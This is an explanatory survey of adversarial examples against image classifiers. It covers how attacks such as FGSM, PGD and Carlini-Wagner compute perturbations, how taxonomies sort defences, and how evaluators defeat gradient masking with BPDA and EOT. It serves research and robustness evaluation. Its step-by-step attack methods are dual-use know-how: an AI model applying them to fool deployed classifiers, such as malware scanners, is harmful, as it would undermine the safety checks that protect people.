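# Defences against adversarial examples: modified training data, modified networks and augmented networks

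## What adversarial examples are and how attacks compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. In the best-known cases, a person sees no difference between a photograph and its altered copy, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly puts the copy in an unrelated class, often with high confidence. This is a security problem wherever someone benefits from the model's error, for instance by getting malware past a scanner. Researchers have tried to remove the weakness by changing the training data, changing the model, and attaching other models to it.

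Deliberate evasion is older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting past simple filters by padding their messages with harmless words. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks and gave adversarial examples their name. With barely visible changes, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Their tests on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, indicate that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, reduced it only to 51%.

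The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes such attacks as evasion, which targets a trained model. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate class.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour image. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each measuring 32 by 32 pixels and therefore represented by 3,072 numbers. A neural network uses these numbers to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which people interpret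 as probabilities. The class with the highest value becomes the label.

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and large when the probability is small. The training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

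An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss, by keeping the weights fixed and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Moving the pixels along the gradient makes the network's answer worse.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the changes the exercise would be pointless, since an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), and a norm in which to measure it. Two norms dominate:

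- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets an attack raise or lower each value by up to 8 on the original scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attack can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

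The l2 norm limits the total size of the change, which the attacker can distribute across the values. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses the customary limits of 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 limit of 0.5 allows the attacker to shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, so figures for the two norms are not interchangeable.

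These limits are conventions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard setting of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can recognise nearly all the images altered at that setting.

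### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that needs a single gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. For small changes to the image, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change. An l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker maximises this sum by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

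A classifier with two inputs illustrates the whole calculation. Its weights are (2, −1) and it has no bias, so its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂. It assigns the label +1 when the score is positive and −1 when the score is negative. The input is (0.5, 0.2), and its true label is +1.

1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for an input whose label is +1, stands at 0.37.
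2. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.31), and its signs are (−1, +1).
3. With ε = 0.3 the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the first value and adds 0.3 to the second, which gives (0.2, 0.5).
4. The new score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The label flips to −1, and the loss has risen to 0.74.

The score fell by 0.9. Of this, 0.6 came from the first input (0.3 × 2) and 0.3 from the second (0.3 × 1). In general, an attacker who stays within the budget can lower a linear classifier's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Here any ε above 0.8/3, about 0.27, is enough to flip the label. Random shifts are much less effective. If a coin toss decides the direction of each 0.3 shift, only one of the four possible outcomes flips the label.

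With more inputs the gap widens. Let a classifier have n inputs and weights of average absolute size m. The attacker's shift is then ε · m · n, which grows in proportion to n even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255 it comes to about 96m. Random signs mostly cancel, and their typical shift grows only with the square root of n; with weights of equal size it would be about 1.7m. Many invisible changes add up to a large one, provided that all of them push the same way. (The argument does need the score on the unaltered input to grow more slowly than n; otherwise the extra dimensions would help the defender just as much.)

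The attack also works on deep networks, even though they are not linear. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a plain softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, which is a deeper model, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but people can still read the digits because the images are practically black and white.

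Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers want this linearity because near-linear parts are easy to train. The causes remain disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. Newer explanations include superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers evidence for this from toy models. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) prefer another explanation, the enormous dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to any one class.

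### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the original image and assumes that it holds across the whole budget. In the linear example it does. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

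xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. For an l-infinity budget the projection simply clips each value. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection sets it back to 128. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the pixel can go down again to 126, a correction that a one-step attack has no way of making. For an l2 budget, the projection shortens the total change to length ε whenever it has become longer.

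*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes the earlier Basic Iterative Method, which starts at the clean image and amounts to the l-infinity version of PGD. Mądry and colleagues instead start from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat the run from new points and keep the best result. Using more steps and restarts made the attack somewhat stronger on their MNIST network, where accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps from one start and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

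To test whether an attack could use gradients much more effectively than PGD does, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From these results, they conjectured that an attack with access only to gradients will not find much stronger examples than PGD does. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative.

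### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

Both methods so far fix a budget and then do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues had already searched in this way, with a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) that traded the size of the change against the loss. The later attack is a stronger version of the same idea. For a change δ and a target class t, its l2 form minimises

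‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The function f compares logits: it is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, or zero if that difference is negative. It reaches zero once t has drawn level with every other class, so from then on the optimiser has nothing left to do but shrink the change. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large the attack succeeds with needlessly big changes, so Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 optimisation steps. That makes the attack far slower than a single gradient step.

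They tried seven versions of f, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Logits worked well because they change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example. Probabilities are harder to optimise because softmax is nearly flat where the network is confident, so an optimiser that starts there hardly moves, even when an adversarial example is close by. For one objective built on probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

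The attack is targeted: the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The attacker can also require the target label's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which yields examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. In one extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one step in 255, was enough to cause misclassification.

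For the two-input classifier above, the smallest l2 change runs straight towards the boundary between the labels and has length 0.36. It ends at (0.18, 0.36), where the score is zero, and any further move in the same direction flips the label. The change shifts the first input by 0.32, which exceeds the l-infinity budget of 0.3.

### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need the model to compute the gradient. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence in place. If they also design the attack around that defence, researchers call it an adaptive attack.

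In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Akhtar and Mian describe an extreme case in which Su and colleagues changed only one pixel per image. Their method used no gradients. It started with 400 random candidates for the pixel's position and colour, varied them at random, and kept those that did better, judged by the network's output probabilities. They reported success on 70.97% of the images they tested.

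A transfer attack may not need queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often carry over between networks with different designs, or with no training data in common. Among six MNIST models, examples made for one caused error rates between 2% and 87% on the others. Akhtar and Mian class transfer attacks as black-box attacks, as many writers do, but the two deserve separate names because a defence can stop one and not the other. Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attacker throughout and defend this as realistic, since keeping the weights secret does little to stop someone who can train a substitute.

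### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every possible change within the budget. Nobody can try every change to 3,072 numbers, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives only an upper bound, because an attack not yet devised might succeed where the known ones failed. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defended image classifiers, uses a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks named AutoAttack so that the figures are at least comparable.

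The two accuracies can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

How much the choice of attack matters is clear from a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training. They then tested it at 8/255:

| Attack | Where the attacker computed the gradients | Accuracy |
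|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Every row describes the same network and the same budget. Testing only with the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. Testing only with examples transferred from an ordinarily trained copy would have shown almost no loss of accuracy, even though the network misclassifies more than half of its inputs under a 20-step white-box attack.

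## The three families and what each claims

Researchers had proposed many defences by the end of 2017, including adversarial training, the one used in the last table. Akhtar and Mian sorted these defences by whether the defender changes the data, changes the network, or attaches another model to the network. Researchers still use this scheme in 2026, but they disagree about the boundaries between the categories, which Akhtar and Mian themselves have changed.

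### Data, network and add-on

Defences in the modified training data family change the examples a network learns from. One is adversarial training. Akhtar and Mian call its basic version a "brute-force" strategy because it needs more data and longer training. A milder defence adds random noise to the training images, which they say helps only slightly.

The same family includes changes to the input at test time. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which the defender hopes includes the perturbation. Random resizing and padding move the pixels, so a perturbation computed for their original positions no longer fits. Foveation applies the network to different regions of the image. Unlike adversarial training, these methods need no new training. They are grouped with it because the defender still works on the images and leaves the design of the network alone.

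Modified-network defences add layers or subnetworks, or replace the loss or the activation functions. Parseval networks, for instance, constrain the weights so that no layer can greatly amplify a small change in its input. DeepCloak inserts a layer just before the classification stage to switch off the features that differ most between clean images and their attacked copies.

Augmented networks, which Akhtar and Mian call network add-ons, keep the trained network and attach an external model. Akhtar and Mian's own contribution is the Perturbation Rectifying Network, a defence against universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a classifier on almost any image). The defender adds extra layers in front of the classifier and trains them, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged, until the classifier gives an attacked image the same label as the clean one. A separate detector examines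 what the extra layers have removed. If it finds a perturbation, the classifier labels the cleaned image.

Akhtar and Mian distinguish modified networks from augmented ones by whether the original model changes. Modifying a network changes its architecture or parameters during training, while augmenting it leaves the original model intact and attaches an add-on at test time. They give no similar test for separating modified training data from modified networks, and say only that the data family does not deal directly with the learning model. This leaves the boundary unclear, because training on different data also produces different weights.

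### A right answer or an alarm

A complete defence aims to make the classifier label attacked images correctly, which is the network's original goal. A detection-only defence aims to recognise attacked images and reject them. Akhtar and Mian apply this division to modified and augmented networks, but not to modified training data.

The omission matters little for their own examples, since adversarial training and JPEG compression both aim to produce correct labels. But a detector can also work directly on the input. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, adopt the three families and the rule almost unchanged. However, they list a method that detects universal perturbations, partly from the pixel values, under altered training or input, where the 2018 scheme has no place for a detector.

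Complete defences and detectors need different measures of success. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered images, all of which fool the undefended classifier. A complete defence that labels 450 of them correctly has a robust accuracy of 45% on this set. A detector that catches 850 has a detection rate of 85%, but it turns those errors into refusals rather than correct labels, and the classifier still mislabels the other 150. The detector will probably also reject some clean images, which the 85% doesn't count. Whether a refusal is good enough depends on the application. A website can ask for another photograph, but the vision system of a moving car has to act on the images it gets.

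Some systems are meant both to detect adversarial examples and to classify them correctly. MagNet rejects images that are far from the clean images it was trained on, and slightly reshapes nearer ones before passing them to the classifier. Akhtar and Mian list it under detection only, although the reshaping is meant to produce the right label. They list their own Perturbation Rectifying Network, which also combines a detector with a correction, as a complete defence.

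The table sets out the scheme with one example for each combination.

| Family | What is changed | When | Who must retrain | What is claimed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified training data | The examples the network learns from | Training | The network's owner | Right answer | Adversarial training |
| Modified training data (input at test time) | The input | Test | Nobody | Right answer | JPEG compression |
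| Modified network, complete defence | Layers, loss, activations or weights | Training | The network's owner | Right answer | Parseval networks |
| Modified network, detection only | The set of classes, with one added for adversarial examples | Training | The network's owner | Alarm | Additional class (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Augmented network, complete defence | Nothing in the network; a model in front of it | Test, once the add-on is ready | Nobody, but the defender trains the add-on | Right answer | Perturbation Rectifying Network |
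| Augmented network, detection only | Nothing in the network; a check on its predictions | Test | Nobody | Alarm | Feature squeezing |

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's prediction for an image with its predictions for simplified copies, which have fewer colour levels or are smoothed. It flags the image as adversarial if the predictions differ by a large amount.

### Placements that strain the rule

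Akhtar and Mian discuss "brute-force" adversarial training under modified training data, but they list the version by Mądry and colleagues, which trains on PGD examples, under modified networks. The rule technically permits this because the training changes the network's parameters. By the same reasoning, every kind of adversarial training could be classed as a modified network, which would leave little in the data family besides input transformations.

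The likely reason is that Mądry and colleagues described their method as robust optimisation, which means minimising the loss under the worst perturbation in the budget, and that sounds like a change to the training objective. In practice the network learns from attacked images, as in the "brute-force" version. Akhtar and Mian similarly discuss a method by Shaham and colleagues under gradient regularisation, a kind of modified network, although it minimises the loss over worst-case adversarial examples at each update of the weights. It would be more consistent to class both methods under modified training data.

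Detectors attached to inner layers are a clearer departure from the rule. SafetyNet passes activation patterns from the late layers to a separate classifier, which compares them with the patterns of training images. Metzen and colleagues attach a small detecting subnetwork to the inner layers, and Li and Li feed statistics of the convolution filters to a cascade of classifiers. All three are listed under modified networks, but under the rule they are add-ons if the original weights stay as they are and the network computes the same labels as before, because reading an inner layer requires access to the network but doesn't alter it.

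Akhtar and Mian count some detectors of this kind as add-ons. One, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how typical an input's internal features are and how uncertain the network is about it, then gives both estimates to a separate classifier. This is hard to distinguish in principle from SafetyNet. The additional class of Grosse and colleagues, however, is rightly classed as a modified network, because it changes the original network by adding an output that the network must be trained to use.

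The most puzzling placement is that of a method by Lee and colleagues, who train a classifier together with a generator, a second network that keeps producing new perturbations against it. The classifier learns to label both the clean and the perturbed images, so the method is in substance adversarial training with a learned attacker. Akhtar and Mian call it an add-on because Lee and colleagues propose to train any network this way. But a method that suits any network can still change it. This one changes the classifier's weights and needs no external model at test time, so the placement contradicts the rule.

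A generator can also serve as a purifier, a model that removes perturbations from the input before it reaches the classifier. Shen and colleagues use one this way, and their method is clearly an add-on. Yet Akhtar and Mian class a separate data-transformation module by Wang and colleagues, which has the same purpose, under modified input. The rule does not specify which family a method belongs to when an external model modifies the input.

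### How the 2021 survey redrew the lines

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues surveyed the field again in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), after more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences had appeared since the first survey. They summarised the 2018 families as modifying the target model, modifying the input, and adding external modules, "mainly detectors". This summary no longer included modified training.

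Akhtar and colleagues now classify adversarial training as model alteration, and treat it as the most common kind, because it changes the model's weights by means of different training samples. Their other model alterations mostly use ordinary training data and change the building blocks of the model, such as the loss, the activation functions or the overall architecture. This resolves the odd treatment of Mądry and colleagues, whose work is now placed at the head of all adversarial training. The drawback is that "model alteration" covers two very different jobs for the defender, preparing new data and designing a new network. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two is often abstract.

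Input transformation became a separate class from anything done in training, and it took in many purifiers. Defense-GAN, for instance, learns what clean images look like and replaces the input with a close match that should no longer contain the perturbation. The 2018 rule would class it as an add-on. The add-on class therefore lost many of its complete defences and kept mostly detectors, which the new glossary defines as external mechanisms. Akhtar and colleagues observe that work on detection had become slightly less popular in the leading venues, and suggest this may be because it is ad hoc.

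Certified defences form a further class because they come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can fool the model. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that most of them alter the model, so sorting only by where a defence acts would put them under model alteration. The 2021 scheme also sorts by what a defence guarantees, which makes it less tidy but more informative.

The revision corrected some of the old anomalies and created new ones. A newer method by another group, which trains a generator jointly with a classifier, now counts as model alteration, as the 2018 rule would have required. But one detector listed among the add-ons replaces the last few layers of the network with a Bayesian module and then fine-tunes it. Under the old rule that is a modified network, even though it aims to preserve the original performance. Another detector is listed among the input transformations,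 although Akhtar and colleagues describe it as external. They also note that learned image compression could equally count as an add-on.

### Other ways of sorting

The three families are still in use after the survey's own revision. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distinguishes modifying the training process, altering the model's internal structure and adding an external plug-and-play module. This is close to the 2018 scheme, with two differences. The first group contains only training, so a defence that perturbs the input at test time counts as a module. The paper also divides modules by position. A pre-processing module changes the input and may therefore change the label, while a post-processing module changes the scores that the classifier reports and can keep the label unchanged.

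*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides defences into data-based, model-based and detection-based groups, and places adversarial training in the data-based group. Detection-based defences add processing to the input or the output and change neither the training data nor the model. The detection-based group matches the family of augmented networks, except that it includes only detectors, so a purifier does not clearly belong to any of the three groups.

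*Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reverses the order by first separating complete defences from detectors, then dividing only the complete defences into the three families. This removes the problem of the inner-layer detectors, because detectors no longer have to be assigned to a family. Methods can still be misclassified, however. The paper counts the method of Mądry and colleagues as a detector, although that network labels every input and rejects none.

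Other authors cut the field into different pieces:

- *SAGE* (2025), on systems that detect network intrusions, uses four categories: adversarial training, other changes to the training process, robust network design and input preprocessing. Its purpose is practical. A selector chooses among ten defences for each sample, so the categories describe a toolbox.
- *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) opposes reactive defences, which deal with attacks on a finished network, to proactive ones, which aim to build a resistant network. Detection and input transformation are reactive; adversarial training, distillation and certified defences are proactive.
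- Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, group defences of image classifiers under model modification, re-training, pre-processing, defences against patches and "others". An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image, so this grouping mixes the place of the defence with the kind of attack.
- *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a preprint without peer review, has eight categories. Four of them are named after training, architecture, transformation and detection, and three after mathematical tools (uncertainty, optimisation and information theory). The eighth is for hybrids.

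Finer schemes can mix different criteria, as the eight categories do. Some are named for where the defence is applied (architecture), some for what it claims to do (detection) and some for the mathematical tool it uses (uncertainty). The detector by Feinman and colleagues uses uncertainty to detect adversarial examples, so going by the names, it fits two categories. Adding categories does not help much if their criteria differ, and a "hybrid" class only collects the overlaps. Schemes with only three groups can also overlap. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) has one group for artificial training samples and another for randomness at test time that makes gradients unreliable, and it describes its own method as a combination of all three of its groups.

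Four of the schemes classify five well-known defences as follows. A dash marks a defence that a scheme does not list. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the class probabilities it produced for the training data.

| Defence | Akhtar and Mian | Chen and colleagues | *SAGE* | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Modified training data, with one version under modified networks | Modified training or input, with one version under detectors | A category of its own | Re-training |
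| Defensive distillation | Modified network | Modified network | Robust network design | Model modification |
| Feature squeezing | Add-on, detection only | – | Input preprocessing | Others |
| Purifiers built on generative networks | Add-on, complete defence | Add-on | – | Others |
| MagNet | Add-on, detection only | Detector | – | Others |

Classifications agree well on defences that change the network but poorly on those that add something outside it. Feature squeezing, for example, fits two categories because it transforms the input into simplified copies and then compares predictions to detect adversarial examples. A defender can also use the transformation without the comparison.

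The US standards institute avoids the issue by organising its report by type of attack. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on predictive systems (evasion, poisoning and breaches of privacy) from attacks on generative ones, which include prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the document then offers mitigations for each type of attack. This order is more useful to a reader who knows which attacks to expect, while Akhtar and Mian's is better for someone who has a finished classifier and wants to know which defences can still be applied to it.

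### What the place of intervention leaves out

Where a defence intervenes affects who can use it and what resources it needs. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface cannot retrain it, but it can compress the images it sends or pass them through a purifier first. SafetyNet requires access to the inner layers, and adversarial training requires the training data and the resources to retrain. Chen and colleagues note that most modified networks need retraining, while purifiers built on generative networks need extra computation. Vakhshiteh and colleagues name three aims for a defence: little change to the architecture, nearly unchanged accuracy and undiminished speed. A defence's family gives a first indication of which aim it may fail to meet.

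Dividing defences into those that give right answers and those that raise alarms leaves out the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Fu and colleagues study attackers who can only submit inputs and read the scores. An earlier post-processing module called AAA counters these attackers by distorting the scores while keeping the predicted label, so that an apparent improvement can mislead their search. AAA is an add-on, but it only makes adversarial examples harder to find. It is neither a complete defence nor a detector, because an example that fools the bare classifier also fools the protected one and raises no alarm. Nor does it hinder attackers who use only the label, which it leaves unchanged.

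A defence's family also does not show how strong the evidence for it is. Accuracy under attack with the AAA defence fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when Fu and colleagues changed only the attacker's strategy, so that the attacker alternated between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever progress stopped.

Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey has a section on miscellaneous modified networks that includes bounded activation functions and additive noise, which were tested in experiments with particular attacks. It also includes a method by Raghunathan and colleagues with a proof that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can push the test error on MNIST above 35%. Akhtar and Mian point out this difference in the text, but their taxonomy does not separate defences with proofs from those supported by experiments. They also put gradient regularisation and gradient masking under one heading. Masking makes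 gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist, so a defence that works by masking may only look robust.

Surveys that attach scores to the families can mislead for the same reason. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a best result of 95.8% on MNIST for defensive distillation and list two older attacks beside it, the fast gradient sign method and one that changes only a few pixels. Akhtar and Mian had already reported in 2018 that distillation fails almost completely against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give 94% for MagNet, although Carlini and Wagner had defeated it with slightly larger perturbations, as Akhtar and Mian also noted.

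Chattopadhyay and colleagues classify defences better in their chapter on object detection, where the software must locate objects as well as name them. They first separate certifiable defences from empirical ones, then divide the empirical ones into changes to the model and changes to the sample.

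## How strong attacks test a defence

Unless a defence comes with a proof, its measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran two versions of PGD against the same CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The versions differed mainly in the loss they maximised. The network's accuracy fell from 93.52% on clean images to 89.48% under one version and 0% under the other. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

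All three figures are upper bounds, so only the lowest matters. *RobustBench* notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), even for a network with a single layer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this gives the attacker an advantage, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

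An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results image by image, counting an image as a failure if any attack fools the network on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 400 of 1,000 images, with 150 images in common. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%. Together they fool the network on 650 images, so its accuracy under attack is at most 35%.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

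A serious test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, because running more of the known attacks isn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence, with knowledge of those details and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

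The commonest reason why a standard attack fails against a vulnerable network is gradient masking, which only hides the adversarial examples from attacks that follow the gradient. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built, whether or not the designers intended it. They found three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a calculation that is numerically unstable.
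- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time. If the defence resizes each image at random, the gradient for one size is a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. With a slope of 0.5 at each of 50 steps the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, and with a slope of 1.5 it is over 600 million.

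### A rounding step and how to get past it

The two-input classifier from the first section, with the score s = 2x₁ − x₂, illustrates shattered gradients. Suppose a defender rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees them. Rounding leaves the input (0.5, 0.2) unchanged, so the score is still 0.8 and the label is still right. If an attacker nudges x₁ to 0.51, rounding returns it to 0.5 and the score does not change. The loss is flat around the input, so its gradient is (0, 0). The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, and returns the input unaltered. PGD from the same starting point also fails, however many steps it takes. An evaluator who trusted these attacks would record the input as robust at ε = 0.3.

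But the defence has only hidden the direction in which to search. The adversarial example from the first section, (0.2, 0.5), is still within the budget. Rounding leaves it unchanged, its score is −0.1, and the classifier gets it wrong.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, recovers that direction. The attacker runs the real defence, rounding included, to compute the output. To compute the gradient, the attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since rounding returns almost the same number that it receives, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. For a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, this gives

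∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

In the example, the gradient of the loss is then (−0.62, 0.31), the same as without the defence, and a single step with ε = 0.3 leads to (0.2, 0.5).

The same replacement works for many steps that clean an image, because their designers want the output to look like the input. For other steps the attacker needs a closer match, such as a ramp function in place of a staircase function. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues also found that the replacement should be used only to compute the gradient. When they used it to compute the output as well, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. Tramèr and colleagues add that BPDA suits functions that are almost differentiable and should not be used as a general-purpose tool for others.

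An attacker can also work without gradients. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 0.8 to 1.0, giving a slope of 2. A black-box attack that takes large enough steps can therefore outperform a white-box attack that relies on the true gradient.

### Averaging over randomness

Strong attacks handle randomised defences differently, by averaging the slope of the loss over several random draws. Suppose an attacker computes the slope for one pixel ten times, with a new draw each time, and gets +3 six times and −2 four times. Relying on a single draw would move the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. The average of the ten is +1, which gives the right direction for the defence as a whole.

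Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies this averaging at every step of the attack. If t is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient, and the attacker estimates it from n draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

An attacker can attack a random defence by averaging gradients over several draws of its random values. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws these values, but not which ones it will draw. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step to defeat a defence that switches off neurons at random. If a defence is also non-differentiable, the attacker can combine this averaging with a differentiable approximation of the non-differentiable part.

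Randomised classifiers also make a successful attack harder to define, because they may label the same image differently on different runs. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues examined a randomised classifier that mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

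Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables when gradients vanish or explode. If a defence moves every image to the nearest one that a generative network can produce, the attacker can search among the images that the network produces, without having to differentiate through the defence's search.

### Warning signs

Designers can mask gradients without noticing it. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

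- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything that a single step can, so it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** The white-box attacker has strictly more information. If it doesn't help, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero.** An attacker who may change the image without limit can always turn it into something else, so any failure is the attack's.
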